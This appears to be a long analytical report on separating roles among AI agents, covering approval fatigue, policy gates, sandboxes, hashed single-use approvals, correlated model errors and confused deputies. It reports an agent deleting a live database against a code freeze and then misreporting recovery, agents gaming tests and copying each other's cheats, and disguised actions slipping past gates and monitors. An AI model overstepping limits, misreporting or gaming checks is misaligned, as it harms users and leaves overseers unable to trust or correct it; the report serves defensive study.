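Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people stop reading carefully.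 Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were working on a project set up for the study and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough that counting reviewers is a poor way to judge how much protection they provide.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer also approved most real requests to go beyond the sandbox (about 99%) and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Human and automated attackers still found ways to mislead it, and the researchers warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

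AuthorityLens counts any approver as one principal, whether human or automated, even one that never refuses anything. It also counts a fixer and a defender that run on the same model as two principals, even if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop's fixer proposes 100 dangerous changes, and each needs one approval. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a person would let about 86 through and the automated check about 11, but m(x) for deploying a change would be 2 with either approver.

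## Enforcing the division: instructions, gates, sandboxes and approvals

The argument's second premise is that the system enforces the division between roles. If the shop's fixer must wait for the defender's approval, something has to stop the fixer from going ahead without it. The owner could rely on an instruction to the model, a program that checks each action, a limit set by the operating system or a person who approves changes, and these options differ greatly in strength.

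### Instructions to the model

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a project for SaaStr. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The user had repeatedly declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization boundaries* points out that the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential still gave it access to the live database. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

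Jing tested how well such instructions work by telling Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then judged 150 proposed actions, five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the dangerous actions disguised in a form that a filter might not recognise.

Jing's scoring was harsh because it counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that nobody was there to answer and the agent would approve its own request. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous action, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. An attentive person could have stopped some of the dangerous actions, so the results apply best to agents that work unattended.

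The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An owner who tests the fixer's instruction once and sees the fixer wait for approval therefore learns little about whether it will wait next time.

### A gate, an executor and an auditor

Jing's alternative moves the checks outside the model and divides the work into four roles:

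- The planner, which is the agent, drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person.
- The executor confirms that the approval is valid and carries out the action.
- The auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

In the shop, the fixer would be the planner. It would submit a new access rule but have no credential for changing the database, so only the executor could put the rule into effect. The gate applies 17 rules, and the agent cannot edit the gate, its rules or the records.

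Jing wrote 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 54 |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 |
| Disguised dangerous actions | 122 |
| Misuse of an approval, such as altering a file afterwards | 31 |
| Broken components, such as a missing rules file | 32 |

Five of the disguised actions could not have run on any system, which left 117. Jing compared eight versions of the system, and the table shows five of them.

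| Version | Disguised actions that got through | Openly dangerous actions that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple gate | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full role structure | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Same, plus a check that approved files are unchanged | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Same, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The study's headline result, the 7.7% in the last row, covers only the disguised actions. The same version let through nearly a quarter of the openly dangerous ones. These figures also count every referral to a person as approved, although in real use the system treats no reply as a refusal. The rates would therefore be lower with a careful approver but about the same with a careless one.

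### What the sandbox contributed

The number of disguised actions that got through fell from 115 in the first version to 9 in the last. The simple gate stopped 64 of them, the rest of the role structure stopped 15, and the sandbox stopped 27.

The sandbox's 27 have nothing to do with separating roles, because a single agent doing all three jobs in the same sandbox would face the same limit on which files it could change.

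The 15 are hard to attribute because that step added several protections at once, including better records and refusal when a component fails. Even the gate's 64 are open to interpretation. The gate separates proposing an action from permitting it, but AuthorityLens would not count it as a second principal because it only applies fixed rules. The agent can still do anything those rules allow on its own.

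The sandbox figure also comes partly from a simulation. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. That is close to the simulated 7.7%, but the simulation had predicted that five other actions would take effect. One of the five actions that did take effect deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area, which the sandbox should have prevented.

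A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran the same actions with the sandbox and its approval step switched on, then with both switched off. In 88 comparable pairs, 45 actions ran only with both switched off, and none ran only with both switched on.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a similar design, in which the process that reasons cannot act and an independent validator checks each action it proposes. Fokou tested the validator by sending it harmful actions directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. It blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and refused no legitimate actions. The higher figure doesn't show that this design is better than Jing's, because Fokou and Jing each wrote their own set of attacks.

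Jing excluded collusion between agents from the study. The tests pitted one untrusted agent against ordinary software, so they provide little evidence about a team in which several agents go wrong together. If the shop's gate forbids any rule that exposes the customer table, it will refuse such a rule however many agents request it. But if the gate allows any rule that the defender has approved, a fixer and a defender that collude can get any rule through.

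### Why the system refused legitimate work

The final version refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. Jing's first estimate was 20.4% because the simulation had misclassified five harmless reads as changes.

The gate refused none of the 54. It allowed changes in the workspace and in a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed them only in the agent's working folder, so the gate could approve a task that the sandbox then blocked. An owner could avoid many of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted locations.

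This is worth doing for security as well as convenience. If the sandbox keeps blocking the fixer's genuine repairs, the owner may switch it off and lose the protection that stopped 27 of the disguised actions.

### Approving the exact change, once

Suppose the shop's fixer submits a patch that limits each customer to their own orders. The defender reads and approves it. Before the executor applies the patch, the fixer edits the file, and the new version lets any logged-in customer read every order. If the approval refers only to "the repair to the access rule", the executor will apply a change that nobody has reviewed. The fixer might have introduced the flaw by accident while tidying up its work.

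To prevent this, the gate can record a hash of the approved file. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so even a tiny edit changes the hash. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file and does not run it if the two hashes differ.

Jing's first implementation tied approval to the description of the action rather than the file itself. In seven tests that altered a file after approval, two of the altered files ran and deleted a decoy. Once the system checked the file, none of the seven ran. Across all 31 cases of approval misuse, the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to disguised actions, which are a separate problem.

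An approval should also work only once. Suppose a bad repair corrupts some orders on Monday morning, and the defender approves a script that restores Sunday night's backup. If the fixer runs the same script again on Friday, it will erase four days of orders. The hash will still match because the script hasn't changed, but the approval made sense only on Monday.

An earlier version of Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The executor itself records each use, so a failure elsewhere in the system cannot leave a used approval valid.

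The auditor needs complete records to notice any of this afterwards. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the entries, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. A team of agents would often write at the same time. Making each program wait its turn stopped the losses but made each write take about four and a half times as long.

Jing found four faults in the system, all by running it rather than reviewing its design. One was a bug that made the system refuse certain requests automatically, which looked like extra caution. To find out whether the shop's division of roles is enforced, its owner should therefore try to break it on a copy of the shop, including by altering an approved patch and reusing an approval.

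### Writing, approving and running in L3M

*L3M*, by researchers at Amazon, applies the same idea to the whole life of a program. A writer can edit the program but not run it. A gate uses a hash to approve the program's exact bytes, and any later edit cancels the approval. An executor can run the approved bytes but not change them.

In the simplest case, an agent edits a file of build instructions and only a person can approve it. The approval hash covers the build file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, because an agent could otherwise change what the instructions do without touching the approved file. The agent also can't supply its own settings when the instructions run.

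A longer process divides the work between two agents:

| Stage | Agent | What it can read | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch outside libraries | Builder | Public lists of the libraries needed | Yes |
| Build the program | Builder | Private source code | No |
| Run the program | Runner | The finished program | No |

Once a stage has read the private code, no later stage gets network access. If the build needs another library, it fails instead of reconnecting. The runner can write only to a new, empty folder.

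Because of this split, neither agent can both write and run a harmful program. But building a program can itself run code, so the build stage needs its own sandbox. And if the parent agent passes on every program automatically, a harmful one will still run, although without network access and with only one folder to write to.

L3M also restricts how permissions spread. An agent can give the agents it starts only the permissions it is allowed to pass on, and it can never add to its own. The researchers proved mathematically that the code checking these grants enforces such limits. The proofs cover only individual checks. The researchers argue, but have not proved, that the checks combine into a secure system. The proofs also don't protect an owner who grants too many permissions at the start.

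The restrictions reduced the number of tasks L3M solved. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' computer skills, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when it could run shell commands without review, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off. Some of Claude Code's lead is probably due to L3M being an early, untuned version, since L3M trailed even with unreviewed shell access. The experiment did not measure how many attacks the restrictions stop.

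### How carefully people approve

In many systems the final check is a person. As the previous section described, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%.

Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that many of these rules allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A company might believe that every risky command needs a second party's approval when the agent can act alone on many of its employees' computers.

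Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and explain what the agent is trying to achieve, so they may get more attention. However, users might reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

The tester experiment also shows how little a second approver can add. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

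Results from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These results are less reliable because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The automated check is weaker on subtler cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

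### Reserving approval for high-impact changes

One response to these findings is to ask people for approval less often, so they can focus on the changes that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Asking for approval less often probably helps but is unlikely to be enough, because most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early in a session. The shop's owner would have some advantages over the testers, such as knowing the shop and caring what happens to it. The owner could also ask for better evidence than the text of a command. The approval request might include the old and new access rules side by side, with the results of testing both on a copy of the shop as a stranger, a customer and a member of staff.

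L3M puts a reviewer model between the agent and the person. By default, the reviewer judges only actions that L3M can't undo and whose reach nobody has limited in advance, and it may suggest a safer way to do the same job. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the request or defend it, and a person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

In the Terminal-Bench experiment, L3M reviewed only shell commands, which made up about a quarter of the agent's tool calls. Disagreements that would go to a person arose in 2.4% of the reviews, or roughly six in every thousand tool calls. A person could plausibly read that many carefully. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds and required about 2.6 extra model calls. The reviews had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent solved.

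The person sees only disagreements, so if the agent and the reviewer both wrongly consider a command safe, it runs without anyone else checking it.

Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to which changes need approval. The shop's fixer can undo a new access rule in seconds, but if the rule exposes the customer table for an hour, restoring the old rule will not recover the copies that strangers have downloaded. The owner should therefore require approval for any change to the rule.

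### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet published controls specific to teams of agents. It is writing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls, which includes one on separation of duties, to different kinds of AI. One overlay would cover multi-agent systems, according to *COSAiS Use Cases*.

NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue drafts one use case at a time. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the multi-agent overlay only as a proposed use case. (The project's new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.) The only available outline, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers systems that make predictions. Until the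 multi-agent overlay appears, organisations have to work out for themselves how the general controls apply to a finder, a defender and a fixer.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges among the ten main risks of agents (OWASP, 2025). Its standard for checking the security of AI systems, AISVS, has three levels of requirements, from basic controls for every AI application to advanced ones for systems that face sophisticated attacks.

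According to LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the standard requires isolated tools, an identity for each agent, a way to shut agents down and human approval for high-impact actions. Jing cites its requirement that application code or a policy engine, never the model, make access decisions. Under that requirement, telling the shop's fixer to wait for approval would not count as access control. OWASP (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard in September.

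The joint guidance from national cyber agencies, released by the US agency CISA (2026) on 1 May, comes closest to describing a divided team. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defining separate roles, such as an orchestrator, a reader and an "actuator" that makes changes, with clear boundaries between them. A central policy service should check each request as it arrives, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

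Under the agencies' approach, moderate-stakes actions need the agreement of several agents, and high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need a person, so an agent can't avoid review by classifying its own request as minor.

This is stricter than L3M's default, under which a person sees an action only when two models disagree about it. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out a fixer that can change who sees customers' addresses, even with all these safeguards.

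The guidance recommends agreement among several agents without requiring them to run on different models. The shop's owner could follow it by having two copies of the same model approve each repair.

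## Whether separate agents fail independently

Two copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes. The argument's third premise is that the agents don't fail together like this, but in practice they sometimes will, so it matters how often they do.

### The chance that both agents fail

Suppose the fixer writes a bad access rule in a fraction p of repairs, and the defender would overlook a bad rule in the same fraction. Let F be 1 for a repair where the fixer fails and 0 otherwise, and define D in the same way for the defender. Both agents fail when F × D = 1, so the chance of that is the average of F × D. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far F and D rise and fall together:

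P(both fail) = p × p + Cov(F, D)

The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of F and D. Each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ is 0 if the agents' failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same repairs. The table shows the results when p is 1%.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | How much the defender cuts the risk |
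|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2 times |
| 1 | 1% | Not at all |

A modest correlation between the agents' failures removes most of the benefit of separating them, because p², the chance that both fail if their failures are independent, is very small when failures are rare. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the defender overlooks 1% of bad rules on average but about 31% of the bad rules the fixer writes.

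Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two agents with different failure rates, p₁ and p₂:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the earlier example, where the fixer failed 5% of the time and the defender 10%, a bad rule got through in one in 200 repairs if their failures were unrelated and one in 20 at worst. With ρ at 0.3, it got through in about one in 41 repairs.

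With three agents, knowing the correlation between each pair isn't enough to work out how often all three will fail together. If each agent fails 1% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, all three might never fail together, or the third might fail whenever any two do, which would happen 0.31% of the time.

Agents that have nothing in common can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's older theory of this effect to AI models that write, defend and test software. Suppose half of the shop's repairs are easy and half are hard. The fixer gets 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong, and the defender overlooks 2% of bad rules in easy repairs and 18% in hard ones. Their average rates are still 5% and 10%, but a bad rule now gets through in 0.82% of repairs instead of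 0.5%, even though the agents fail independently within each group.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently. The versions would run side by side and a vote would decide the output. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

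Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

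The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In the early analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so the overlap did not come from one set of classmates. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two ways the points could be arranged. Knight and Leveson had already used experience from an earlier experiment to remove ambiguities from the specification, and they blamed these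 faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study is limited because it covered one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that they are useless.

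In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different tools and both had failures. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

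Many of these agents made the same geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they are nearly in a line.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting a single bad program.

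### Errors that language models share

Two language models can have the same blind spot because one is derived from the other, or because both learned from the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
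|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. An owner who uses the best available model in every role may therefore get agents that make the same mistakes.

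The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula because it measures how similar two models' wrong answers are when both fail, while ρ measures how often they fail on the same questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured ρ for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It averaged 0.46 on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 0.38 on a harder exam. If the shop's fixer and defender each failed 1% of the time and their failures were correlated to this degree, the defender would cut the risk by a factor of two to three.

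Correlations between pairs of models also understated how often all the models failed on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model missed the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

Overlap on this scale greatly reduces the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

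9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar result for 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

These studies used exam-style questions on which the models failed far more than 1% of the time. ρ may differ for rare mistakes in security work, and there is some reason to expect it to be higher. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Many security weaknesses also involve unusual inputs.

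*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on code review, which is closer to the defender's job. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and the same number of correct ones. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. None of the ten would make a reliable defender under these conditions, though one with access to more evidence might do better. Weak reviewing is a different problem from correlated failure, because a defender that approves nearly everything will miss the fixer's mistakes whichever model the fixer runs on.

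No study yet gives a value of ρ for a finder, a defender and a fixer working as a team. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that all three roles fail together when they share a model. The support for this hypothesis comes from results for pairs of programs and for models that judge other models.

### When one agent copies another

In the cases described so far, the agents failed together without any contact. An agent can also fail because it has seen another agent fail, even if neither would usually make the mistake alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of imitation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

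Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The agent was not allowed to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted a program that failed the test or reported the fault. A cheating agent might make its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

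When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents (6%) with an empty record cheated.

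Rejecting a cheat did little to stop it from spreading. In experiments that changed only the label, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had later overturned a cheat's acceptance reduced the share of agents copying it from 96% to 68%.

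Vaid suggests two reasons. The first is that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining what they did. The second is that a cheat gives agents working code for passing a test that every honest program fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see the method.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record didn't label the cheat, an honest agent's message naming the faulty test cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents (64%) to 18 (21%). Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

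To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

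About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not be immune. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

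### What carries over to agents with different roles

Vaid's cheating agents all had the same job, so the results apply most directly to a series of fixers, or to one fixer that reads about past repairs. Suppose an earlier fixer closed a finding by blocking only the exact request in the finder's report, and the record lists the repair as accepted. The next fixer may do the same, even if it would have rewritten the access rule properly without that example.

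The defender can't copy the fixer's code, because its job is to judge the code. It might read the same record and conclude that repairs like this one are acceptable, but Vaid did not test whether past approvals make a reviewer more lenient.

The experiment with an AI reviewer gives mild support for separating roles. The reviewer caught almost every cheat, even though it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents it judged. A model can therefore enforce a rule when its job is to check work, even if it often breaks that rule when its job is to pass a test.

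But these cheats broke an explicit rule and were visible in the code, so the reviewer only had to recognise them. A defender that shares the fixer's mistaken belief about who counts as a stranger has no such rule, and could read the whole repair without seeing anything wrong. The 94% figure is also a poor guide to how often a real fixer would cheat, because no honest program could pass the tests in the experiments. In the shop, the fixer can usually pass the tests by repairing the rule.

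Agents might also collude to get around the people who supervise them. Neither the correlations nor the imitation experiments measure how likely that is.

### A different model for the defender

Running the fixer and the defender on models from different companies removes some causes of joint failure but leaves others, as these examples from the shop show.

| What the two agents share | How both could fail | Would another company's model help? |
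|---|---|---|
| The same model | Both consider data safe if a visitor must log in to read it | Often |
| Public training data | Both learned an unsafe kind of access rule from published code | Only a little |
| Context | Both read a note wrongly describing the customer table as test data | No |
| Requirements | The owner told both that staff may read all orders, but forgot that former staff still have accounts | No |

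Using agents from different model families has a small measured benefit. In Chen's general test, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. For two agents that each fail 1% of the time, that difference would cut joint failures by about an eighth.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Because individual error rates were high, much of the overlap would have occurred even with no correlation.

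Choosing a weaker model for variety can therefore let more bad rules through. Suppose the fixer gets 5% of repairs wrong. A defender from the same family overlooks 10% of bad rules, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the fixer's. A defender from another family overlooks 20%, with a correlation of 0.26. By the formula, bad rules get through in 2.9% of repairs with the first defender and 3.3% with the second. The owner should choose the first, even though its errors are more correlated with the fixer's.

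Using a mix of models is worthwhile when they are equally capable. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much reliability a vote among five programs would add if the programs failed independently. Programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of that gain, compared with 24% for programs from a single model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. None of the prompts assigned a role such as defender, but the result is a reason to doubt that new instructions alone will change which mistakes a model makes.

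Whether two models come from the same company is only a rough guide to how different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares models by how well a program can compress their answers together. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

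The shop's owner could measure the overlap more directly with a test that Ghanem proposes. The owner counts how many faulty access rules the defender misses in two sets, one collected from some other source and one written by the fixer. If the defender misses 10% of the first set and 25% of the second, the ratio is 2.5, and the defender is much worse at catching the fixer's mistakes than those from the other source. A ratio near 1 would mean that the two fail independently. The owner would need enough faulty rules of both kinds for a reliable count, and would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

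Using a second company also means another contract, and another supplier that can see the shop's data.

### Separate context and checks without AI

Running agents on different models does not necessarily stop them from imitating each other. Hu and colleagues found that agents running on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat. To prevent imitation, the owner has to control what each agent sees.

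In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw an accepted cheat and then, in the same conversation, worked on a new problem with an empty record. 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The shop's defender could likewise start each review in a new conversation that includes the proposed rule and the finder's original request but not the fixer's reasoning or a list of past approvals. It would have to work out some things the fixer already knew, which takes time and adds to model fees. It would also lose useful history, such as a warning that a similar repair once locked out the warehouse staff. The owner could keep that history and remove only the rejected cheats, though Vaid did not test whether deleting them stops their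 spread.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. For the shop, a hidden test might log in as a randomly chosen customer and request another customer's order. An ordinary program can run this test, and it will catch a rule that lets every customer read every address, even if all three agents consider the rule safe.

Such a program shares no training data with the agents, and neither does a policy gate or a mathematical proof that a rule meets its specification. Ghanem points out that their weakness is coverage. The hidden test checks customers' accounts, so it won't detect that former staff can still read orders unless somebody thinks to include them. If the owner has the fixer's model write the tests, they may omit the same cases that the repair missed. Somebody also has to decide who should have access and update the tests as the shop changes.

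## When one agent can act through another

The argument's last premise is that no agent can steer another into misusing its authority. Running the agents on different models doesn't guarantee this, because a fixer can act on a false report that it would never have written. The problem is much older than AI agents, and the best-known account of it is about a compiler, a program that translates code.

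### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

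The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, but could not specify which one it was using. Hardy could not blame the code that saved the notes, because that code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to save notes there.

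Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the notes. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to hand over.

The shop's fixer is in a similar position. Its permission to change access rules comes from the owner, but its reasons for making a particular change come from the finder and the defender. For each repair, the fixer could receive a capability that works only on the rule named in the finding, instead of holding a permanent credential for the whole database. A false report about that rule could then never lead the fixer to delete the backups.

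But a capability can't ensure that the change to the rule is good. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which wrote to the wrong file, the fixer may edit the right rule and make it worse.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define what it means for a system to be free from confused deputy attacks. They relate this to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted data. The shop's team couldn't work under a strict version of that rule, because the finder's job is to turn replies from a public website into changes to the database. The owner has to let some untrusted input influence the database, and check it before it does.

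### A false finding on its way to the fixer

The finder can't change anything in the shop, but it can cause a change by reporting something false. In the earlier example, a customer's note claimed that a delivery partner needed to read every order, so the fixer opened the orders table.

A false finding can also shut down a healthy service even when there is no attacker. Suppose the finder sees the payment page sending card details to an unfamiliar address and reports a leak. The address belongs to the shop's payment company, which moved to a new server last week. If the other agents believe the report, the fixer takes the page offline and the shop can't sell anything.

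Each agent has a chance to stop these claims, but only if it looks at something other than the previous agent's account.

| Agent | What it receives | What it would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Pages and records, some written by strangers | Whether it observed the fault itself or only read about it |
| Defender | The finder's report | The logs, and the owner's lists of delivery partners and payment addresses |
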